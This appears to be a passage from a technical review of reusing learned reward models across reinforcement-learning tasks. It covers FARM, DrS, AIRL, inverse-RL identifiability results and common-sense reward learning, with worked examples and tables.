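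You and colleagues conclude that the benefit declines as the target moves away from the source tasks. The drop from 46.2% to 21.6% fits this, but the seen tasks gained least even though they are at distance zero. Distance alone therefore cannot explain the order of the results.

Room for improvement might explain the difference in gains. If training from scratch already comes close to the best possible score on the seen tasks, no reward model can add much. Suppose the best possible score is 0.90 on two tasks. Going from 0.80 to 0.88 on one is a 10% gain that closes 80% of the gap to the best score, while going from 0.50 to 0.73 on the other is a 46% gain that closes only 57.5% of it. Measured by the share of the gap closed, transfer would have worked better on the task with the smaller percentage gain. Much longer runs from scratch could give a rough estimate of the best possible score on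 each task, but the paper reports none.

The percentages also depend on how close the baseline is to zero. On three other held-out users, late scores ranged from about −1.5 to −0.13. An improvement of 0.06 would be a 4% gain from −1.5 but a 46% gain from −0.13. The 10.0% average for seen tasks covers a data-rate task and a mixed rate-and-delay task, but omits a seen energy task that appears in the per-user results. You and colleagues left that task out of their plot of gain against distance because its percentage gain was too large for the axes. If the average included it, the seen group might come first instead of last.

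The evidence for a decline among unseen tasks comes from three tasks, one moderate and two hard. FARM's reported mean gain of 29.8% on unseen tasks is the average of these three, and the moderate task accounts for just over half of the sum of their gains. All three have a rate-and-delay objective, which also occurs among the source tasks. A target that combined data rate with energy use would be a sharper test, because no source task has that combination and the shared reward agent failed on energy. The paper evaluates such targets but does not include them in the tabulated averages. It also reports a correlation of 0.80 between two measures of distance from the source tasks, but this is not evidence that either measure predicts the gain.

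### Negative transfer and missing repeats

As with CenRA's Meta-World scores, the averages may hide targets that did worse with transfer. You and colleagues report positive transfer "in most evaluated cases", which implies some exceptions. Their heat map of individual users uses blue for negative transfer, but the accompanying discussion does not examine any user who was worse off.

The paper doesn't report how many random seeds it used. The only error bars are in a comparison of the two sequence networks, and they reflect fluctuations late in a run. These fluctuations can be small even when a run with another seed would settle at a quite different level. Without repeated runs, the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of FARM on the hard tasks can't be interpreted, and even the 10.6-point lead over CRA on the moderate task is uncertain.

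### What the adapter adds

FARM's lead over the frozen CRA agent cannot be credited to the adapter alone, because the two systems also differ in the history window, the task description, the experts and the variable weight. The experiments do not include a run with the same frozen model and routing but no adapter, which would isolate the adapter's effect. FARM was compared only with the frozen form of its predecessor, not with a version whose whole reward model keeps learning, although further training had improved CenRA's average return in every domain. The experiments also lack a run with an untrained reward model of FARM's design, which would be the counterpart of ReLara in the CenRA experiments.

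Other work has studied adapters on reward models in isolation. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for a robot task, then adapted it to a preference about how to do that task, such as keeping the arm to the right while closing a drawer. It froze each weight matrix W and learned a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 256 × 256 layer with thin matrices of width 16, the correction has 8,192 parameters, compared with 65,536 in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original.

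They compared the adapter with retraining the whole reward model, using simulated preferences and five seeds. With 400 preference comparisons on the drawer task, policies trained with the adapter averaged 4,622 on the original reward, and those trained with the fully retrained model averaged 3,412. On a button-pressing task with 200 comparisons, the adapter's policies averaged 1,044 and the retrained model's averaged 210. The retrained model overfitted to the few new preferences and lost much of what it had learned about the original task. But it sometimes served the new preference better. With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, it scored −18 on the preferred style and the adapter scored −94.

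Marta and colleagues also varied the adapter's weight from 0, which leaves the frozen model unchanged, to 1. Larger weights gave more of the new style and less of the original reward. An adapter therefore seems a good choice when the new task keeps most of the old one and data are scarce. Marta and colleagues concede that it may not be enough when the model needs large changes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) instead places the correction outside the old model, by adding a learned residual to a prior reward. In principle, the residual could cancel a wrong prior.

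FARM combines an adapter with FiLM, and their effects can overlap. In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026) compared the two on a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward so an agent can plan. A second network generated either the adapter or the FiLM parameters from a few episodes of random behaviour. FiLM reached a return of 714 with 1,280 parameters. An adapter of about the same size reached 548, and an adapter needed 4,800 parameters to match FiLM. The largest adapter had the highest return, 917, but was 72% as large as the model it adapted. If reward models behave similarly, a small adapter may add little to FARM's existing FiLM conditioning.

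In the same experiments, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil found that training the base model and the adapter generator together worked better than training the generator afterwards on a frozen base. FARM adds its adapter afterwards. But their frozen base had learned only to control a two-legged walker before it was used for a different robot, a larger change than most of FARM's targets seem to require.

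*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how wrong the frozen model can be before an adapter stops helping. The base model scores camera images by how well they match a written goal. The adapter has 0.2% as many parameters as the base and learns from known regularities of the task, for example that a pole leaning left should get the same reward as one leaning equally far right. Over five seeds, the adapter brought the model closer to the true reward in all four tasks tested.

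Koussios and colleagues then degraded the base model step by step. In most tasks, there was a range of degradation in which the adapted model could train a policy but the base alone could not. Beyond that range, the base could no longer interpret the scene, and adding the adapter was not enough to train a policy. Their adapter never receives the environment reward, so FARM's adapter might work with a worse base if it learns from that reward. FARM's tabulated results don't show whether it does, because they include no group of targets on which the frozen model did serious harm.

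## Dense rewards reused across a family of robot tasks: DrS

CenRA and FARM train their reward models to output bonuses that lead to more environment reward. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell good behaviour from bad, and to reward the policy for behaviour that the classifier rates as good. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) learned rewards for simulated robots this way, froze them, and used them to train new agents on objects that were not used to train the rewards. DrS stands for "dense reward learning from stages", and a dense reward gives feedback throughout an attempt.

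### Why an imitation discriminator stops being useful

Adversarial imitation learning already uses a classifier as a reward. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and the agent receives a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The best-known version is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning).

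If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of both kinds of data, its best possible output is

D(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_A(x)),

where p_E(x) and p_A(x) are the shares of time that the expert and the agent spend in situation x. Suppose the expert spends 8% of its steps holding the object and the agent spends 2%. Then D = 0.8 for holding the object, and the agent has a reason to do it more. Once the agent also reaches 8%, D falls to 0.5. When the agent matches the expert everywhere, D is one half in every situation they visit. A new agent trained on this frozen discriminator would earn the same for reaching towards the object as for holding it.

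Saving an earlier copy of the discriminator may not help much, because that copy has learned to spot the faults of one half-trained policy, and a new agent may make different mistakes. (Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tackles the problem by building a separate reward function into the discriminator.)

A learned reward can train its original policy well but fail to train new ones. Mu and colleagues tested a GAIL reward on a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and moves it to a goal. By the end of training on the source objects, GAIL succeeded about as often as DrS. They then combined the GAIL reward with a reward for each completed stage of the task, but none of the weightings they tried could train new agents on other objects.

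### Success and failure as labels

DrS instead trains the discriminator to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, using the environment's sparse reward to label them. It stores past attempts, so early failures remain available as negative examples after the agent becomes competent. Expert demonstrations are optional and count as successes.

Every state in a successful attempt is a positive example, including the first. Starting positions occur in both successful and failed attempts, so they get a middling score, while positions just before success occur mostly in successful attempts, so they score highly. A single yes-or-no label at the end of each attempt thus produces a graded score along the way. However, a detour in a successful attempt also counts as a positive example.

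Mu and colleagues prove that, for a task with one stage, finitely many states and no randomness, the learned reward ranks the best action in every state above the others. The proof assumes that the policy has become optimal and that the data no longer contains successful attempts with wasted steps. They caution against extending the result to robot tasks.

A robot that has to grasp an object, carry it and hold it still will rarely succeed by chance, so DrS divides the task into stages and uses stage indicators, which are yes-or-no tests of the current state, to track progress. The pick-and-place task has three indicators, which test whether the gripper holds the object, whether the object is within 2.5 cm of the goal, and whether the arm and object are still. The robot approaches the object in stage 0, carries it in stage 1 and brings it to rest in stage 2, and it succeeds when it passes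 the last test. Passing a later test also counts as passing the earlier ones, so a robot that has opened a cabinet door can let go of the handle without dropping back to stage 0.

Each stage has its own discriminator. Discriminator k treats attempts that got beyond stage k as positive examples and all others as negative. If the arm grasps a mug but drops it on the way to the goal, the attempt is a positive example for discriminator 0 and a negative example for discriminators 1 and 2. A failed attempt can therefore provide an example of a good approach.

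### Keeping later stages ahead

The policy receives

R(s′) = k + α tanh(D_k(s′)),

where s′ is the state after the action, k is its stage and D_k is the raw output of that stage's discriminator. The tanh function squeezes this output into the range from −1 to 1. Mu and colleagues set α to 1/3. The table compares the resulting rewards with those for a larger α.

| Stage | Reward with α = 1/3 | Reward with α = 0.6 |
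|---|---|---|
| 0, approach | −0.33 to 0.33 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 1, carry | 0.67 to 1.33 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 2, come to rest | 1.67 to 2.33 | 1.4 to 2.6 |

With α = 1/3, the lowest reward in stage 1 is twice the highest reward in stage 0. With α = 0.6, the ranges overlap, so an agent could raise its reward from 0.4 to 0.6 by dropping the object. In general, rewards in stage k are below k + α, and rewards in stage k + 1 are above k + 1 − α. The later stage therefore always gives a higher reward if k + α < k + 1 − α, or α < 1/2.

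This ordering applies to single steps and doesn't guarantee that the best overall plan is to advance. Suppose a mistaken discriminator pays 1/3 for hovering in place and −1/3 for each step towards the object, while stage 1 pays 1 per step. Mu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, so hovering forever is worth (1/3)/(1 − 0.8) = 1.67. If the object is four steps away, approaching it and then staying in stage 1 is worth

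−(1/3)(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) + 0.8⁴ × 5 = 1.06.

The agent does better by hovering, as in the corridor example. With α = 0.1, hovering would be worth 0.5 and approaching would be worth 1.75. A smaller α therefore makes this failure less likely, but it also weakens the guidance from a good discriminator.

Ending the episode at success could create another problem, because the agent would receive the success reward of 3 only once, whereas staying in stage 2 could be worth up to 2.33/0.2 = 11.7. The reward therefore has to continue after success, or success has to bring a large enough bonus.

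### New objects, same stages

Mu and colleagues define a task family as a set of tasks that share the same success criteria but may differ in objects, starting positions and dynamics. They tested three families from ManiSkill, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, learning the reward on some objects and reusing it on others. In one family, Turn Faucet, an arm rotates a tap's handle to a target angle. In another, Open Cabinet Door, a one-armed mobile robot opens a door and leaves it still.

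| Task family | Objects for learning the reward | Objects for reusing it | Compared with the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-Place | 74 | about 1,600 | Similar |
| Turn Faucet | 10 | 50 | Similar |
| Open Cabinet Door | 4 | 6 | Worse |

For each family, a new agent learned to handle all the test objects from scratch, using soft actor-critic and five random seeds. Mu and colleagues published learning curves for these runs but no table of final scores. In all three families, the learned reward outperformed a "semi-sparse" reward, which equals k in stage k. The semi-sparse agents had only limited success even though they received the same stage information, so the discriminators contributed a good deal.

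Agents trained with two other learned rewards, VICE-RAQ and ORIL, never succeeded. VICE-RAQ had already failed on the source objects, so its result is weak evidence about transfer. An agent that learned a DrS reward from scratch on the test objects would have been a more useful comparison, and ReLara served as this kind of comparison in the CenRA experiments. Without it, we don't know how much learning the reward earlier helped.

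The shortfall on Open Cabinet Door may be due to having only four training doors, or to the difficulty of moving the base and arm together. The hand-written reward was also very detailed, with more than 100 lines of code and 20 adjustable parameters, and took ManiSkill's developers over a month. The DrS stage indicators took seven lines and one parameter, so somewhat worse performance could be an acceptable tradeoff.

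The stages were essential in Pick-and-Place. With two stages instead of three, new agents still learned from the reward, but more slowly. With one stage the reward failed, even though the original agent had learned the source task about as well as with the full method. The exact boundaries between stages mattered less. Loosening the test for reaching the goal from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm made little difference.

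### Reusing the policy as well

Learning a DrS reward also produces a policy, which the new agent could start from. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned this policy on the Pick-and-Place test objects with the learned reward, a hand-written reward and a semi-sparse reward. All the runs improved quickly at first. The learned reward then gave the best results, slightly ahead of the hand-written one, while results with the semi-sparse reward varied widely between runs. The old policy and the old reward seem to work well together, but because every run started from the old policy, the comparison doesn't show which of the two is more valuable on its own.

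In a simpler experiment, Mu and colleagues learned a reward on a 17 × 17 map and reused it on a map where two gates had moved. New agents solved the second map with the learned reward but did poorly with the sparse reward. The paper states that transferring the old policy directly would not work, but its published curves compare only rewards. The policy and the reward model both received only the agent's immediate surroundings and the positions of the agent and goal as input, so it isn't obvious that only the reward would transfer.

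The DrS paper also tested a change in dynamics by increasing the damping in HalfCheetah's front leg joints. The reused reward performed about as well as the hand-written one, whereas the sparse reward failed. However, the paper defined success as a total of more than 4,800 on the hand-written reward, so DrS still required a hand-written reward in this case.

### When the robot has to infer the stage

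Reuse is plausible in the manipulation experiments because the source and target tasks share both their success criteria and their stages. The new agent also receives stage indicators during training, so the stage index k is correct even if a discriminator misjudges a new object. The agent doesn't need these indicators after training. A simulator can easily supply k, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that such direct access to the task's state is often unrealistic for physical robots.

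Later systems estimate the stage from camera images. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) trained a model called REDS on three simulated tasks (opening a door, opening a drawer and closing a drawer). They then froze it and used it to train agents to close a door and a window. These agents did as well as or better than agents trained with a REDS reward learned from the target task itself. This transfer is broader than changing the object, although each new task still involved a familiar action.

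Kim and colleagues also compared REDS with DrS on a real furniture-assembly task, using 300 demonstrations for each method. After 150 practice episodes, the average number of completed subtasks rose from 1.10 to 2.45 with REDS and from 1.05 to 1.10 with DrS, even though a person identified the stages for DrS. Correct stage labels are therefore not enough if the reward within each stage is poor. Both rewards came from the task the robot practised, so the comparison did not test reuse.

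Inferring the stage introduces a new kind of error. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a reward much like that of DrS, a stage number plus bounded progress within the stage, but inferred both from images and trained a separate reward for each task. When they removed a separate check that the gripper held the object, the model moved on to the next stage too early, and robots often carried an empty gripper to the target. The ordering of the stages can't prevent this, because a wrong stage number k puts the state in the wrong reward range. Even with the check, success at picking up a cube was 63%, compared with 96% for a hand-written reward.

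*SARM* and its successor aim to make the stages less dependent on a simulator or a particular task. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) criticises DrS for relying on simulator states and needing a discriminator for every stage. It also calls DrS purely state-based, although Mu and colleagues had obtained similar results when they added three-dimensional point clouds to the reward's input. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced task-specific stages with 21 basic actions, such as pulling and pouring, that recur across tasks. On ten tasks, its model's squared error in estimating progress was 0.020, against 0.036 for ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns partly from demonstrations played backwards. The test used new demonstrations of familiar tasks, so the result supports sharing stages among known tasks more than reusing them on unknown ones.

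In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reuse on more varied tasks. They trained a reward model on demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks, along with other robot data, and used it on 18 long tasks outside its training data. They first trained each new policy to imitate 20 demonstrations of its task, which gave an average success rate of 7.8%. After further training, the average was 6.8% with the sparse reward, 22.6% with ReWiND's reward and 31.8% with RoboLongR's.

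In these tasks, a scene can look finished even when the robot has skipped a step. If the task is to put an object in a drawer, closing the empty drawer leaves a scene that looks almost the same. RoboLongR therefore uses earlier images and trains on demonstrations with their segments in the wrong order. The target for these demonstrations is zero from the first misplaced segment onwards. Without this training, success fell to 24.3%. However, the method may penalise a different order that would have worked.

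Chen and colleagues also corrected the reward model during training on the new task. After three consecutive failed attempts that had each received a high score, they updated the model to lower its scores for those attempts. Success was 31.8% with these corrections and 28.4% without them, compared with 7.8% for imitation, so the frozen model achieved 86% of the gain over imitation. The corrections lower the score of every step in a failed attempt, including those the robot got right, because failure at the end doesn't show where the mistake was.

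## Rewards inferred from experts and moved to new dynamics or tasks

DrS learned its rewards from attempts that the environment had marked as successes or failures. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, because it uses an expert's demonstrations to infer a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. That reward can in principle train a new policy when the expert's actions no longer work, for example because a robot has lost the use of two legs, whereas a policy copied from the expert can only repeat those actions.

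Inferring a reward from an expert is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Most methods rule out the zero reward by assuming that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, which favours varied actions. Such an expert usually picks the best action but sometimes picks others, so we can infer how much better one action is than another from how often the expert picks each. Even then, adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations from one environment are not enough to tell whether the inferred reward contains such a term.

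### Hidden shaping in a rewired corridor

For example, suppose a robot with two buttons is in a corridor with three cells (left, middle and goal). Button A moves the robot right and button B moves it left, and a robot that runs into an end wall stays where it is. The true reward is 0.1 for every step that starts in the goal cell. Under the best policy with γ = 0.9, the goal cell has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the left cell 0.81.

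Suppose the inferred reward is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential V equals these values. The reward model receives only the cell and the button, so it has to rely on the cell T(s, a) to which each button led during training:

r̂(s, a) = r(s) + 0.9 V(T(s, a)) − V(s).

| Cell | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −0.081 |
| Middle | 0 | −0.171 |
| Goal | 0 | −0.090 |

Pressing A every time earns the most, as it should. If the robot is then rewired so that A moves it left and B moves it right, the frozen reward still penalises B, so the best policy for this reward presses A forever and stays against the left wall. Its true return is zero, although pressing B would earn 0.81. More training cannot help, because the agent has already found the optimal policy for that reward.

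The shaping would have been harmless if the module had used the cell the robot actually reached. The robot would then lose 0.081 per step, or 0.81 in total, by staying at the left wall, and nothing by heading for the goal.

### Separating the reward from the shaping: AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem with AIRL, a variant of GAIL in which the discriminator has the form

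D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but f remains informative because it must equal log π(a|s). Under the entropy assumption, this is the value of the action minus the value of the state. The corridor table holds the same quantity without the entropy bonus, so an unrestricted f is just the kind of reward that fails after rewiring.

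Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can capture the shaping and uses the actual next state. The function g takes only the state as input, so it cannot encode what each action did in the original environment. The designer reuses g in the new environment.

They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the value of each state up to a constant, under several conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the environment must be deterministic and training must reach its optimum. The dynamics must also link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. (The leftover constant is harmless in a task that never ends, since it changes every policy's return equally.)

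A ring of four cells shows why the links matter. If every action moves the agent one cell clockwise or anticlockwise, the agent always alternates between odd and even cells. Adding −1 to the reward on even cells and +0.9 on odd cells then changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so demonstrations cannot rule out this addition, even though it depends only on the state. In a new environment that lets the agent stand still, an agent on an odd cell could collect the extra 0.9 at every step by staying there.

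### What happened to the maze and the ant

AIRL's main transfer tests changed either the environment or the body. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the wall was moved so that the path around it was on the right instead of the left. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the ant's body and crawled with the hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy copied with GAIL scored −58.8, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

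Two later papers repeated the tests. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained 175.5 on the ant with AIRL's state-only reward and 46.1 when the reward could also depend on the action. The corresponding maze scores were −8.1 and −19.3 (higher is better). *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports 111.7 on the ant and −8.9 in the maze for the state-only version. The state-only reward's advantage over a copied policy on the ant therefore seems real, but its ant scores in all three papers are between about a third and just over half of the true reward's score in the original experiment. The 2022 paper's variant of AIRL, which adds a weight function, reached 298.1 on the ant, so much of the shortfall probably comes from how AIRL learned the reward rather than from restricting it to states.

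Restricting the reward to a function of the state can still hurt performance. Qureshi and colleagues object that locomotion rewards normally include a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward cannot represent. Results from Fu and colleagues are consistent with this objection. When they tested imitation without transfer, the state-only version scored 891.9 on HalfCheetah, and the version that could use actions scored 1,839.8.

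In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tried to learn a reward that depends on actions but not on their effects under the original dynamics. Their discriminator takes separately compressed codes for the state and action, which carry as little information as possible about the next state. The method also averages over discriminators from different stages of training, because the final one may no longer accurately score the behavior of a policy early in training. They report higher returns than competing methods on four simulated tasks with changed dynamics. However, some true rewards, such as a reward for forward movement, depend on the next state, so removing information about it could also remove part of the reward.

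### Two experts in different environments

Demonstrations from more experts can resolve the ambiguity without restricting the form of the reward. In the rewired corridor, a second expert with the same goal presses B. The table penalises B, so this demonstration rules the table out.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two such experts are enough. A false addition to the reward escapes notice only if it acts as shaping in both environments at once. That requires potentials v₁ and v₂ such that, for every state s and action a,

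v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)],

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only solutions. For |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, so the test is whether a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics has rank 2|S| − 1. The original and rewired corridors pass it. So did all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 states and a matrix of rank 35.

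In some environments, no number of experts can determine the reward, because part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. An expert who enjoys sunshine acts like one who doesn't, since neither can affect it. This ambiguity is harmless, though, because a new agent cannot affect the weather either.

A reward can therefore be reused without being fully known. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward consistent with the two experts yields an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. Equivalently, adding the third environment must raise the matrix rank by exactly |S|, which accounts for that environment's own unknown potential.

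They tested this in a grid with 400 states, where each state included a wind direction the agent could not influence. Demonstrations under four different wind distributions did not determine the reward, but the inferred reward still produced the right policy under a new distribution. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, while full identification required 799. The reward still transferred from environments with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 to one with shocks of size 0.6. The size of a change in dynamics is thus a poor predictor of whether a reward will transfer.

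### When there are only finitely many demonstrations

These theorems assume exact knowledge of each expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how badly transfer can fail without it. Their example has two states and two actions, and the expert receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions don't affect the next state. In the second, one action taken in state 0 changes the next-state probabilities by a small amount β.

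The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But since neither expert has much control, the negative of the true reward explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment where actions determine the next state, an agent trained on this reversed reward loses about 4.81. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 with the discount factor of 0.9.

They replaced the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different the two environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that it cannot detect, and these sets can be compared by the angles between them, as one would compare two planes. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The second angle, θ₂, shows how close the environments come to sharing another undetectable change. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in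 any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants of the problem. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound about four times as large.

With a single expert, the guarantee covers only environments close to the original. The bound includes a term that grows with the largest angle between the old and new environments, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that term. So two source environments should be very different from each other, but if there is only one, the target should be similar to it.

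The bounds are too loose to use as estimates. For the usual entropy bonus, one factor is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which is 4¹², or nearly 17 million, for four actions and γ = 0.9. An experiment in a windy grid did show the predicted direction of the effect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred a reward from experts facing north and east winds. When stronger winds made these two environments less alike, the reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with reassigned action commands, much like the rewired buttons.

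### Does a large environment solve the problem by itself?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in large environments AIRL can almost always recover a transferable reward from a single expert. Their condition is that only constant functions of the state keep the same expected value after each step the expert takes. This is equivalent to rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of the expert's state-to-state probabilities, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They model an unknown P as a random matrix and prove that the condition holds with high probability as the number of states grows.

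The condition does not appear to be sufficient, because P averages over the expert's actions. If every action has the same effect, the expert's behaviour carries no information about the reward, yet P can still have the required rank. A condition that Rolland and colleagues attribute to earlier work avoids this problem by comparing actions. It requires that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. The random-matrix result is also less suited to mazes, where each cell leads only to its neighbours, than to environments where any state can lead to any other.

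Zhang and colleagues note that later implementations of AIRL, including *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), had transferred poorly in some settings, and blame the learning algorithm. Over five seeds, they compared PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, with soft actor-critic, which also reuses old experience. The best results came from inferring the reward with PPO and training the new policy with soft actor-critic. This performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in three maze transfers and two ant transfers, one of which doubled the length of the ant's legs. Rewards inferred with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. Transfer may therefore fail because the reward was learned badly, even where the theory permits a good one.

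### Choosing where to watch the expert

If some pairs of environments are much more informative than others, a designer who chooses among them needs fewer demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turned this into an algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a fixed set with different dynamics and requests demonstrations there.

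The algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how much each possible change in the reward would alter the best policy. It takes the next demonstration from the environment whose best policy would change most in response to the reward changes that earlier demonstrations revealed least about.

The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert's degree of randomness is known, and that the first phase is long enough but takes at most half the budget. Under these assumptions, after n rounds of m demonstrations, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nm), however many dynamics are available. For dynamics outside this set, the bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that matter there but cannot be learned from any of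 the available environments. More demonstrations from the same set do not change this term.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations drawn from ten available dynamics and was then tested on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly different" sets, all ten dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree, while the "mixed" sets included some nearly redundant dynamics and some unlike the rest.

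| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly different sets, taking the environments in turn did almost as well as choosing them, so most of the gain came from variety. Choosing them mattered more in the mixed sets. The version without the first phase did best in both columns, although the guarantee does not cover it.

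In the last two rows, a reward inferred in one environment did worse on unseen dynamics than a copy of the expert's policy from one environment. AIRL's reward had done better than a copied policy on the disabled ant, but it depended only on states. The rewards in these two rows could also depend on actions, so they could contain the hidden shaping from the corridor.

In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells are equally rewarding. All these experiments used simulated experts and environments small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.

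### A "common-sense" reward shared across tasks

So far the expert's goal has stayed the same while the dynamics changed. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) change the task instead. They divide the reward into a known part that defines the task, such as closing a drawer, and an unknown "common-sense reward" that describes how to behave during any task, such as moving at a moderate speed.

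Their method adapts AIRL. Each task has its own policy, but all the discriminators share one learned function f, to which each adds the known reward for its task. Since the known reward already accounts for the goal, f only has to explain the rest of the expert's behaviour. They then froze f and trained new policies from scratch on the sum of f and the task reward. This test, called relearning, checks whether a reward works without the policy it was trained with.

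The experiments used robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and two simple common-sense rewards. One favoured a gripper speed of 0.8, and the other favoured actions of total size 3. Neither depends on the task, so both should be easy to transfer.

With one task and one target position, the original policy learned the expert's speed and action size, but a new policy trained on the frozen reward did not, even on the same task and target. The correlation between the learned and true speed rewards was only 0.18. With five target positions for one task, new policies came close to the desired behaviour at new positions but not on other tasks. The table gives the average speed or action size as a share of the desired value, calculated from the published results for five tasks.

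| Common-sense reward learned from | Tested on | Speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, five targets | New targets, same task | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| One task, five targets | Other tasks | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Six tasks, five targets each | An unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| No common-sense reward | An unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The common-sense reward learned from one task seems to have contributed almost nothing on other tasks, where it produced about the same behaviour as no common-sense reward. This comparison is rough because the test tasks were not identical. When the reward was learned from six tasks, its correlation with the true speed reward rose to 0.88 on an unseen task. The new policies also completed that task in at least 98.9% of attempts, so the added reward barely interfered with the goal.

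Knowing the task reward was important too. Glazer and colleagues ran a multi-task version of AIRL that had to infer the whole reward. Even with demonstrations from the test task, its success rate was only 67.5% in the speed experiment and 63.5% in the action-size experiment.

The identifiability theorems don't fully explain why more tasks helped. Adding tasks cannot remove hidden shaping, because it leaves the best policy unchanged for every task reward as long as the dynamics stay the same. More likely, the extra tasks helped by covering a wider range of situations. An expert on one task visits only a narrow range, where f can distinguish expert from policy by features unrelated to speed. Those features are less reliable across different tasks. If this explanation is right, the six-task reward could still fail on a robot with a different body, which Glazer and colleagues did not test.

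The six-task reward also drew on 30 combinations of task and target, compared with five for each single-task reward, so it may have benefited from more data as well as more variety. The effect of variety is clearer in the comparison between one target and five, because the single-target reward had slightly more demonstrations (60,000 against 50,000) and still failed relearning.

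## Preference-trained rewards that fail to train a new agent

In Glazer and colleagues' tests, the single-target reward guided its original policy but failed to train a new one on the same task. Rewards learned from preferences can fail in the same way. To train these rewards, a person compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, instead of demonstrating the task.

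The reward and the policy develop together in a loop. The current policy, called the sampler, acts in the environment, and the system cuts its behaviour into segments. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares pairs of segments. The reward model then changes to fit these choices, the sampler trains on the new reward, and the loop repeats. Most systems fit the choices with the Bradley–Terry model,

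P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

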